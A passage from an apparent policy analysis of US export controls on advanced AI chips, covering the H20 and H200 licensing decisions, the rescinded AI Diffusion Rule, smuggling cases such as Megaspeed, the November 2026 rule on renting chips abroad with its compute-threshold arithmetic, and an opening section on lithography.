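TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368, and density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9.

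It fell below the first threshold by 32 points of TPP and the second by 0.3 of density, so Nvidia could sell it without even notifying BIS.

The 2023 revision also covered more places. Before November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters needed licences to sell to about 40 countries, and to companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another country under a US arms embargo. This headquarters test stopped Chinese companies from ordering chips through their foreign subsidiaries. It did not clearly cover renting chips, so a Chinese company could still use those in a foreign-owned data centre.

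The H20 calculated more slowly than the H100 but had faster memory. This made it good at inference, because a chip generating text must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the calculations. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to export the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. BIS can impose such a requirement on a single company without publishing a rule. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and supply orders it could no longer use.

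Three months later the government reversed itself and promised licences, its third decision within two years on whether China could have this level of chip. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 per cent of their revenue from the licensed sales, which drew objections because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. By then China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials were discouraging companies from buying it. Largely as a result, Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025.

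### The H200 and the competition for supply

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to customers in China if the US government received a 25 per cent share, as Voice of America's *Законодавці США посилюють контроль за діяльністю Nvidia* reports. The H200 has 6.7 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20, which the same administration had blocked eight months earlier.

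The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review on 15 January for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, an existing chip that the rule names alongside the H200, has a TPP of about 20,900, just below the limit. Only chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule qualify. That condition removes the incentive to design another chip for the Chinese market, as Nvidia had done three times.

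The new policy covers only exports from the United States. Most of these chips come from Taiwan, so Nvidia has to import them to the United States before sending them to China. An independent American laboratory then tests a sample from each shipment. Bringing the chips through the United States also lets the government collect its 25 per cent as an import tariff, which avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports. Trump imposed the tariff in January on a narrow class of chips that includes the H200.

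BIS will consider an application to send H200s to a Chinese multinational such as Alibaba in China, but still presumes it will refuse one to send them to the company's subsidiary in Singapore. Chinese buyers must screen their remote users, and the exporter must give BIS a list of any who are in, or whose ultimate parent company is in, China, Macau, Russia, Iran or four other countries.

Other conditions require the exporter to certify that sales to China will not delay existing or new orders from customers in the United States for any of its advanced chips. Nvidia could not meet this requirement by having plenty of H200s if sales to China delayed American orders for newer models. The exporter must also certify that the Chinese order will not use foundry capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for American users. As worded, this could include chips designed by a competitor.

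The condition makes sense only if the buyers draw on the same limited production. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, when Nvidia had 700,000 in stock, and that Nvidia had asked TSMC to make more. TSMC makes the H200 with the same family of processes as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, so a large order for one can reduce the supply of the other. The H200 also needs high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies make.

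It would be difficult to prove that an exporter had broken this promise. Nobody can observe what a foundry would have made without the Chinese order, and the rule allows for "normal lead times", which are long in a shortage. The certification protects only orders for chips to be used in the United States, so an exporter could supply a Chinese customer before a cloud company filling a data centre in Germany without breaking the rule.

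A simpler backup rule caps the total TPP of each eligible chip model sent to China at half the total that the exporter has shipped to US customers since the model's launch. If an exporter had shipped a million H200s to US customers, it could send 500,000 to China, or a third of the combined total. The cap rises with further US shipments.

Congress had considered a stronger version, the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other embargoed countries. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. Nvidia lobbied against it, while Amazon and Microsoft, which would have been among the first buyers offered the chips, supported it. Congress left it out of the final law in December. BIS's certification a month later kept part of the idea but gave American customers no enforceable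 right.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would instead let Congress review individual sales. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in December 2025, after the H200 announcement. The government would have to notify Congress before licensing advanced chips for China and certain other countries, and Congress would have 30 days to block the sale, much as it can with arms exports. Mast's committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, allowing the full House to vote on it. If the bill became law, the president could still veto a resolution blocking a sale, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

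### The AI Diffusion Rule

The widest attempt at a performance limit was the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last week of the Biden administration. It required a licence to send advanced chips to any country. BIS argued that Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries in countries the existing rules did not cover, and that sending chips even to an ally with good export controls carried some risk of theft or diversion.

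The licence requirement applied worldwide, but BIS planned to treat countries very differently. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* counts 19 low-risk countries, where exports would continue almost freely, and 25 embargoed ones, which would receive almost nothing. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* puts the first group at 18, apparently because it leaves out the United States. Every other country had a quota.

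The basic quota for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027. Dividing by the H100's score gives the number of chips:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 50,000 H100s.

Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per customer did not count towards a country's quota, so the limit would rarely have affected universities and ordinary businesses. A country could double its quota by signing an agreement with the US government on export controls and security.

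Companies that wanted more could apply to become approved data-centre operators. One form of approval would have let a company install the equivalent of up to about 320,000 H100s in a single middle-tier country by the end of 2027. Hyperscalers could get an approval covering many countries, but had to keep at least three quarters of their AI compute in the top-tier countries and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside them. American hyperscalers also had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States. Unlike the earlier rules, the Diffusion Rule limited where American companies could put their own chips.

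The rule also required a licence to export the weights of AI models trained with at least 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published them. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the finished model without paying for the training. BIS reasoned that most of a model's value lies in its weights, because the basic designs of AI models are often public. Without this control, a country that could not obtain a large cluster might still have obtained a model trained on another country's cluster.

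Several governments objected to being in the middle group. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 member states were in the top group, so Poland, Portugal and 15 others faced quotas despite belonging to the same single market. The European Commission said it was concerned and argued that selling chips to the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Switzerland, Israel and Singapore were also in the middle group.

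Nvidia and Oracle criticized the rule, saying that customers facing quotas would turn to Chinese suppliers. Microsoft also criticized it and asked the government to remove the numerical limits for middle-tier countries. Anthropic supported the rule and wanted the exemption for small orders reduced, because a smuggler could split a large order into many small ones. These positions fit the companies' interests fairly well, since Nvidia and Oracle sell chips and capacity abroad and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

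On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that the administration cited the burden on business, the damage to innovation and diplomatic tension with countries given "second-tier" status. On the same day, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world risked breaking US law, because the chips' makers had probably violated export controls. The warning named the 910B, 910C and 910D, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025).

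BIS promised a replacement but took eighteen months to publish one. During that time the Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations without effect, and the older controls on about 40 countries continued. National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become some of the largest importers of AI chips in these years, out of proportion to the size of their economies. All four would have had quotas under the rule.

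BIS formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight, this removed the worldwide licence requirement, the control on model weights and the special approvals for data centres. The replacement added five countries to the existing list and restricted the renting of chips to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives diversion risk as BIS's reason for choosing the five, which include the four large importers in South-east Asia. BIS was therefore again restricting some of the same countries, but it no longer limited the number of chips each could have.

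### How many chips reach China anyway

Nobody has a reliable count of diverted chips, because the people involved try not to leave records. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The estimate relies heavily on news reports about particular sellers and networks. If the middle figure is right and the chips were all H100s, they would have equalled about a third of OpenAI's compute at the start of 2025.

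Criminal cases provide firmer evidence, but only about smugglers who are caught. The Department of Justice (2026) reported in November that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations since the start of the Trump administration, over chips worth billions of dollars. In one Texas case, a company and its owner pleaded guilty after prosecutors accused a network of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. Prosecutors announced the case on 8 December 2025, the same day Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China.

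Reuters assessed demand for restricted Nvidia processors by reviewing more than 150 Chinese documents, such as purchase notices and construction contracts. It found plans and facilities worth over $3 billion that depended on the processors, according to Voice of America. That sum includes buildings and power supplies as well as chips, and buyers may not have obtained the chips they planned to use.

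The biggest unresolved case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. BIS began investigating it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to the Department of Justice. In June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents inspected the company's premises with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation. DTL's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the government announced no charges in its statement.

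Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). Reuters later obtained 110 internal records from 2024 and 2025, and *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (The Straits Times, 2026) carries Reuters' account of them. The $13.3 billion total in that account is a poor measure of the company's trade because it includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions.

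Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary recorded orders for 3,450 H100 servers and 3,066 H200 servers. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, which would make about 52,000 chips, slightly more than the basic quota the Diffusion Rule would have given all of Malaysia through 2027. The seller was Aivres, a Californian company with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List.

The largest order, for $804 million of newer Blackwell equipment, is dated July 2025, a month after Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed. If Aivres filled it, the server maker supplied Megaspeed despite Nvidia's refusal to sell. But Reuters could not establish which orders the parties completed, who used the equipment or whether anyone had obtained the necessary licences. Mint's *Inside Megaspeed’s $13.3 billion AI deals* adds that the records contain no evidence of hardware reaching China. Many of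 the records concern computing services for an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, and a Chinese company that rents chips abroad does not need to smuggle them. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls.

BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, seventeen months after the inspection. By then the press had for weeks been covering a relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's Jensen Huang (they are not relatives) and reports that US officials suspected her of passing information to Beijing. China calls the accusation groundless, and the US attorney general said on 12 November that his department had not established that she was a spy. In early December prosecutors were treating Nvidia as a witness in the smuggling investigations, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas*. Jensen Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia had never sold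 restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them.

Diplomacy seems to have slowed enforcement as well. The listings of Megaspeed and six related companies were the first additions to the Entity List in over a year, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*. Reuters had reported in June that the administration was holding back more than 100 other listings, including DeepSeek's, to avoid worsening relations with Beijing.

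### Do the controls slow Chinese developers?

Supporters of the controls point to the gap in computing power between the US and China. The Ascend 910Cs that Huawei reportedly planned to make in 2026 would provide little more than a third of the compute that OpenAI alone added during 2025. The comparison shows how far Chinese production is from replacing unrestricted imports, although Huawei is not the country's only source of chips.

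Chinese developers have said the chip shortage matters. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies less than a 20 per cent chance of overtaking the leading American developers within three to five years. His reason was that the Americans could devote enormous amounts of compute to research, while Chinese companies used most of theirs to serve customers. Both men had reasons to present their companies as competitive, which gives these statements some weight.

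The controls' effect on AI models is harder to measure. Epoch AI found in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. Critics take the short gap as proof that the controls have failed, while supporters reply that Chinese developers would otherwise have caught up. Neither side can prove its case from this figure, because nobody knows how large the gap would have been without controls. Chinese developers had also legally bought many A800s, H800s and H20s, so the period does not show what happens when a country goes without good chips.

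Opponents argue that the controls cost Nvidia sales and create a protected market for its Chinese competitors. Jensen Huang has said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95 per cent to zero, according to Voice of America. Yet Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026), citing the company's filings, reports that customers headquartered in China brought Nvidia $7.9 billion, about 8 per cent of its revenue, in the three months to July 2026. Both figures can be right if Huang meant AI chips delivered in China, because the filing counts customers by headquarters and covers all of Nvidia's products. Nvidia earned the other 92 per cent from customers headquartered elsewhere, so the lost sales have not left it short of money for research.

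The argument about substitutes is stronger. Developers who have to use Huawei's chips write software for them and report faults in them, which makes the next version easier to sell. But replacement is slow. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips at the urging of Chinese authorities, had persistent technical problems, and went back to Nvidia's chips for training.

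Selling the H200 to China would probably do little to hold Huawei back as long as SMIC and the memory supply limit Huawei's output. Under those limits, Huawei can sell every chip it makes, so imported H200s would add to China's total without displacing many Ascends. On that evidence, allowing the sales gives Chinese developers more compute now in exchange for an uncertain chance of slowing Huawei later. Beijing appears to worry more about the later effect. It discouraged purchases of the H20 even though Chinese developers were short of chips, and in late 2025 it told state-funded data centres to use domestic chips.

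## The November 2026 US rule on renting chips abroad

From late 2023, a company headquartered in China needed a US licence to buy Nvidia's best chips in any country, but it could still rent them. A data centre in Malaysia or Indonesia would buy the chips and sell computing time on them. The Chinese customer uploaded its data, trained a model and downloaded the weights without any hardware entering China. According to National Law Review, demand for the chips shifted from China to neighbouring countries where companies built data centres for this trade.

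The Wall Street Journal described one such arrangement in November 2025. Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, had bought about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in 32 server racks for use by INF Tech, an AI developer in Shanghai. The seller was Aivres, the Californian company named in Megaspeed's order records. The same month, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in South-east Asian data centres.

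BIS restricted renting chips abroad on 19 November 2026 with an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately while the agency collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this wording as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

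### What the rule requires

The main provision is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre provides or will provide more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to certain companies. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the scores of all the chips those companies can use. The companies are those headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo. Those countries include China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

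The threshold applies to the combined computing available to these companies in a data centre, regardless of the centre's total size. Ten Chinese customers with 80 H100s each would put a data centre over the limit, although none of them could train a large model with its share.

Under these regulations, a supplier "knows" a fact if it is aware of a high probability that the fact is true. To show that it did not know about a restricted use, the supplier must obtain information about how the data centre checks its own customers and be able to give that information to BIS. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew. A company selling servers to a Malaysian data centre therefore has to learn who that data centre's customers are.

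According to Holland & Knight, the rule's preamble also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. Read literally, the preamble could bring a Singapore data centre under the rule if a French developer rents chips there and sells a Chinese bank access to its model. The supplier would therefore need to know about the French company's sales.

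BIS will review licence applications case by case. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register keeps a presumption of denial for purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary would now have a better chance of getting permission to rent a large cluster than to buy one.

BIS adds up the computing at "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources and workloads as a single system, so splitting the chips between buildings does not avoid the threshold. A digital connection is enough to link sites. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS might count them together and to consider keeping the computing they sell to Chinese customers separate.

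This makes the limit much tighter for a large cloud company than for a small one. If a hyperscaler's foreign data centres form one linked system, all its Chinese customers at those sites have to share the equivalent of about 750 H100s, while ten independent data centres in ten countries could each provide that much.

Building the chips into a foreign product doesn't avoid the rule either. Section 744.24 removes the de minimis exemption for anyone who knows about the restricted use. BIS also kept the worldwide version of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. A chip made in Taiwan therefore stays under US law after someone installs it in a foreign server. A Malaysian operator could need a US licence to use Taiwanese-built servers for a Chinese customer, even if no American company is involved.

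The rule does not cover data centres in the United States. Chips installed there have not left the country, so there is no export for BIS to license. The rule therefore doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting 1,000 H100s in Ohio, even though the company would need a licence to rent them in Johor. Separate proposals address customer checks at American data centres.

Section 744.24 has one exception, for "commercial recommender systems", which select the products, services or content people see, as ByteDance's TikTok does with videos. The chips must be used for nothing else, the system must not generate new content, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. The exception allows a large commercial use that has little to do with frontier models. But chatbots can run on the same chips, so somebody has to check that a customer who rents them for recommendations doesn't switch to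 running a chatbot.

### How much computing the threshold allows

BIS set the threshold in TPP and did not translate it into hardware. Dividing it by the H100's score gives

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 757.6.

A data centre can therefore provide up to 757 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s would exceed the limit, as would five racks of 72 B200s each. If Indosat's 32 racks are of that type, their aggregate total processing performance (TPP) is about 83 million, roughly seven times the limit.

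This is a small data centre by current standards. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the 95 servers needed to pass the threshold would use about a megawatt. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to scrutinise data centres above 10 megawatts. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive more than twice the threshold amount of computing power in a year without a licence.

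To see what a developer could train within the limit, assume again that each H100 achieves 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak of roughly 10^15 operations a second. In 90 days, 757 of them would perform

757 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.4 × 10^24 operations.

Using 333 B200s gives almost the same answer, because each performs more operations and uses up more of the TPP allowance.

Several Chinese developers have published the size of their models and the amount of text they trained on, so the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token gives an estimate of training compute. The last column of the table shows how long each training run would take on 757 H100s.

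| Model | Developer and release date | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Days on 757 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba, September 2024 | 73 billion | 18 trillion | 7.9 × 10^24 | 300 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 125 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba, April 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 180 |
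| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI, July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 115 |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu, February 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | 260 |

None of these runs would finish within 90 days, but Kimi K2's would need less than one extra month. The threshold would slow a developer working at that scale but not stop it. Reaching 10^26 operations would take more than ten years.

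The estimates are somewhat generous to the developer. DeepSeek reported that V3's main training run used about 2.66 million chip-hours, which implies that its chips achieved around 34 per cent of their peak. At that rate, 757 chips would need almost five months. The table also leaves out the experiments before a training run and the further training after it. It is little help in judging the largest Chinese models of late 2026, which may well have used more compute than any model in the table.

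Serving users can take more chips than the threshold allows. DeepSeek said that it used an average of about 1,800 H800s to run its models for the public over 24 hours in February 2025. An H800 has the same TPP as an H100, so a single data centre below the threshold could have provided fewer than half of those chips.

But a company can serve its users from several places at once, because copies of a finished model don't need to communicate with each other. It could rent 757 H100s from each of several unrelated data centres and send some of its users to each. Training one model across those sites would be harder, because the chips must keep exchanging results. A connection good enough for that might well make the sites "linked". The threshold is therefore better suited to limiting large training runs than to limiting how many people a Chinese company can serve abroad.

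### Deciding which companies are Chinese

Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that the headquarters test already applied to buyers of advanced chips. Suppliers now also have to apply it to a data centre's customers, whom they may never have dealt with.

Some companies are easy to classify. Riot Games makes video games in Los Angeles, but it counts as Chinese because its ultimate parent, Tencent, is based in Shenzhen. A start-up in Singapore with several Chinese investors is harder to classify, because it may have no parent company, or its largest shareholder may be a holding company in the Cayman Islands.

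BIS expects data centres to find out whether someone in an embargoed country has any direct or indirect ownership or control of a customer. It says this is to prevent companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spin-offs. Some Chinese AI companies have already moved abroad. Manus, which makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025.

The rule is less clear about what a supplier should do with the answers to its customer checks. The licence requirement depends on a customer's headquarters and ultimate parent, but the checks cover ownership and control more broadly. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be treating control as part of the test for an ultimate parent. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) goes further and includes among the restricted customers any company that people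 or companies in the listed countries own or control. On that reading, a company headquartered in London could fall under the rule because it has a controlling shareholder in Beijing.

Minority shareholdings create a similar problem. Tencent owns stakes in many foreign companies without being their parent. A data centre would have to record such a stake, and a cautious supplier might treat it as a reason to refuse the sale. The checks surrounding the headquarters test cover many more companies than the test itself.

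### Chips that are already abroad

BIS also applies the restriction after the sale. Suppose a data centre in Thailand buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. Although the chips don't move or change owner, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs a licence just as a new shipment would.

According to WilmerHale, this duty falls on anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware, even if they had no part in importing it. It also applies to foreign data centres that American companies operate. Microsoft or Amazon would need permission to serve Chinese customers above the threshold from data centres in Singapore, just as a local neocloud would. A supplier that ships chips without needing a licence must warn the recipient that a later change of use could require one.

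Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Applying by then is not enough, so they depend on BIS processing their applications in time. Shipments already on their way had a separate 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

It is unclear what law a data centre would break by missing the February deadline. If it bought its chips before the rule and has rented them to the same customer ever since, it isn't exporting anything new or changing how the chips are used. WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify the prohibition such a licence would lift. The rule also doesn't define the "significant" computing that the deadline applies to, although BIS seems to mean anything above the threshold.

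The penalty the rule does mention is "future export restrictions". BIS can't easily inspect or switch off a data centre in another country, but it can stop the operator from getting more American chips. It can also send a supplier a letter requiring a licence for sales to a particular customer, as it did with Nvidia's H20. An operator planning to expand would have a strong reason to comply, despite the weaknesses of the legal argument. An operator that already has all the chips it wants would have less to lose until it needs spare parts or newer models.

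### Nvidia's limit and the incentive to refuse customers

Nvidia had already told data centre operators earlier in November that 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. The article does not explain how Nvidia checks this or what happens to an operator that does not meet the requirement.

The figure resembles a test that BIS set out a few days later in the new rule's preamble. BIS says there that its October 2023 controls already required a licence to send chips to a data centre abroad if a Chinese company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than half of the total compute. The new threshold is instead a fixed amount of computing, so a data centre can pass either test and fail the other.

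| Data centre | Rented to one Chinese company | Aggregate TPP | Over the new threshold? | Over half of the compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s | 700 (100%) | 11.1 million | No | Yes |
| 10,000 H100s | 500 (5%) | 7.9 million | No | No |
| 100,000 H100s | 1,000 (1%) | 15.8 million | Yes | No |

An operator that had followed Nvidia's limit could still need a licence under the new rule. The largest data centres are the most likely to need one, since a tiny share of their business is enough to require it. Nvidia's limit apparently adds all Chinese customers together, while the wording of BIS's older test refers to a single main user.

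Before BIS published its interpretation of its 2023 rule, most cloud companies thought they could rent chips to Chinese customers without limit. By that standard, Nvidia's own limit was stricter than the law required. If BIS's interpretation is correct, the limit was roughly what the law required, but Nvidia adopted it three years late.

The new rule gives suppliers good reasons to be stricter than Nvidia was. A civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction, and a deliberate violation can lead to prison. Suppliers have to rely on data centres for information about their customers, and if that information is incomplete, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a violation. Refusing any data centre with Chinese customers is much cheaper than checking them all, particularly when other buyers are waiting for the same chips.

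Such a policy would hurt neoclouds most. A hyperscaler has a compliance department and can probably persuade Nvidia that its checks are adequate. A small company that rents 200 of its 5,000 chips to a Chinese car maker is well within the law, but it may drop the customer rather than risk its next delivery from Nvidia. Buying from AMD wouldn't solve the problem, because the same rule applies to AMD.

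It is too early to tell how often this is happening. TSMC's reported delays under the foundry provisions show that a supplier may hold back lawful orders while it works out what a new rule requires, but a foundry has different customers and checks. Rental contracts also take time to end, and the February deadline lets existing customers stay for some time.

### Whether BIS can regulate a service

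BIS regulates exports of goods, software and technology, and for many years it held that renting out computing power did not count as exporting any of them. It said so in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed the position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that a company selling computing capacity does not ship or transmit any controlled item to the user. BIS took a similar view of software that foreign users could run on an American server but not download.

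BIS now calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls" (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The best argument for this view is that a chip is a physical export however its owner uses it, and governments have long blocked exports intended for particular uses, such as making missiles. If BIS can stop a chip from going to a weapons laboratory, it can presumably stop one from going to a data centre that will use it for a Chinese AI developer.

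That argument works well when a supplier is about to ship a chip, but it is weaker when a data centre already has the chip and changes customers. BIS can point to its regulations, which define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country. But the data centre has not transferred the chip to anyone, and it has sold the new customer a service that BIS said in 2009 was outside its rules. The argument is weakest for a data centre that has served the same Chinese customer since before the rule, because even the use of the chip has not changed.

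Critics also point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS explicit power to control access to advanced technology through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the additional authority. BIS could reply that an agency may want Congress to confirm a power it already has, since that makes lawsuits less likely. Still, its support for the bill counts somewhat against its current claim that it can act without it.

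Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 expires, and supporters would have to reintroduce it. If a new version passed, it would settle most of the argument about future rentals, but probably not the question of what the law was in 2023.

BIS's October 2023 rule required a licence for chips sent to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS says this phrase always covered chips bought on behalf of a Chinese company, including those in a data centre where such a company was the main user. It tells companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier data centres "contestable".

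The phrase can have that meaning. If a Chinese company asks a Malaysian data centre to buy 5,000 chips and then rents them all, it is natural to say that the data centre bought them for the Chinese company. But BIS did not say so clearly at the time, and its published opinions on cloud computing suggested the opposite. When it issued the 2023 rule, it asked for public comments on how to deal with AI developers' use of rented computing. That suggests it did not think it had already solved the problem, although it may have been asking about customers that used less than half of a data centre.

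The US government generally has five years to seek civil penalties, so deals from late 2023 will remain at risk until late 2028. A company could argue that it had no fair notice of BIS's interpretation, which is a recognised defence against penalties in American courts. To prove that a data centre's main user was Chinese in 2024, BIS would also need records that it may not have.

The rule could shape the market for years without a court deciding whether BIS had the authority to issue it. The Export Control Reform Act, which gives BIS most of its powers, exempts the agency's decisions from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies. A company might have to wait until BIS penalises it and then contest the penalty. Few suppliers would take that risk while they need BIS's approval for other exports.

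### The five additional countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to move them within those countries, even if no Chinese customer is involved. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries where the risk of diversion is high. Holland & Knight's summary also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exemption for sales that involve only preapproved organisations. The other law firms' summaries list only the first five countries, and sales to the Emirates already needed licences under the 2023 controls.

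Recipients headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt, but suppliers must send BIS monthly reports on these shipments, identifying the parties and their parents, the products, the quantities and the TPP. Microsoft can therefore keep adding chips to a data centre in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence. The exemption makes sense if American companies are less likely to let chips disappear, but it gives them an advantage over local companies in some of the fastest-growing markets for data centres.

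For the others, BIS will consider how effective the country's own export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement, so a Malaysian data centre's chances depend partly on what the Malaysian government does. The Vanguard USA adds that the US government will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions or additions to the Entity List. This partly makes up for BIS's lack of authority to investigate abroad.

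Malaysia had begun to tighten its controls before the rule appeared. In July 2025 it started requiring permits to export American AI chips or ship them through the country, which addresses smuggling but does not cover rentals. In the week before BIS published the rule, the Malaysian trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Comparing the two could reveal missing hardware, for example if a data centre has imported 10,000 chips but uses only enough electricity to run 2,000.

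Singapore has been more explicit about the limits of its cooperation. A minister told its parliament in February 2025 that Singapore has no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it expects companies there to take them into account. Later that month, prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. They could bring that case under Singapore's own law because the alleged offence was lying to a supplier. Renting chips openly to a Chinese company involves no such lie, so they could not bring a comparable case against it. Malaysia's planned disclosures would not reveal such rentals, because the chips would still be in the data centre and using the expected amount of power.

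## Chip-making machines and memory from allied countries

The United States does not make the lithography machines that advanced chips require, and two South Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. To keep either product out of China, the US government has had to persuade other governments to cooperate or claim authority over foreign companies. It has done both with ASML, the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines.

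### What an EUV machine does

A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. The narrowest line it can print in a dense pattern is roughly

k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture.

The numerical aperture describes how wide an angle of light the optics gather. The factor k depends on the factory's methods and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and put water between the lens and the wafer, a technique called immersion. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. At the theoretical limit, the two compare as follows:

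DUV immersion: 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nanometres

EUV: 0.25 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 10 nanometres.

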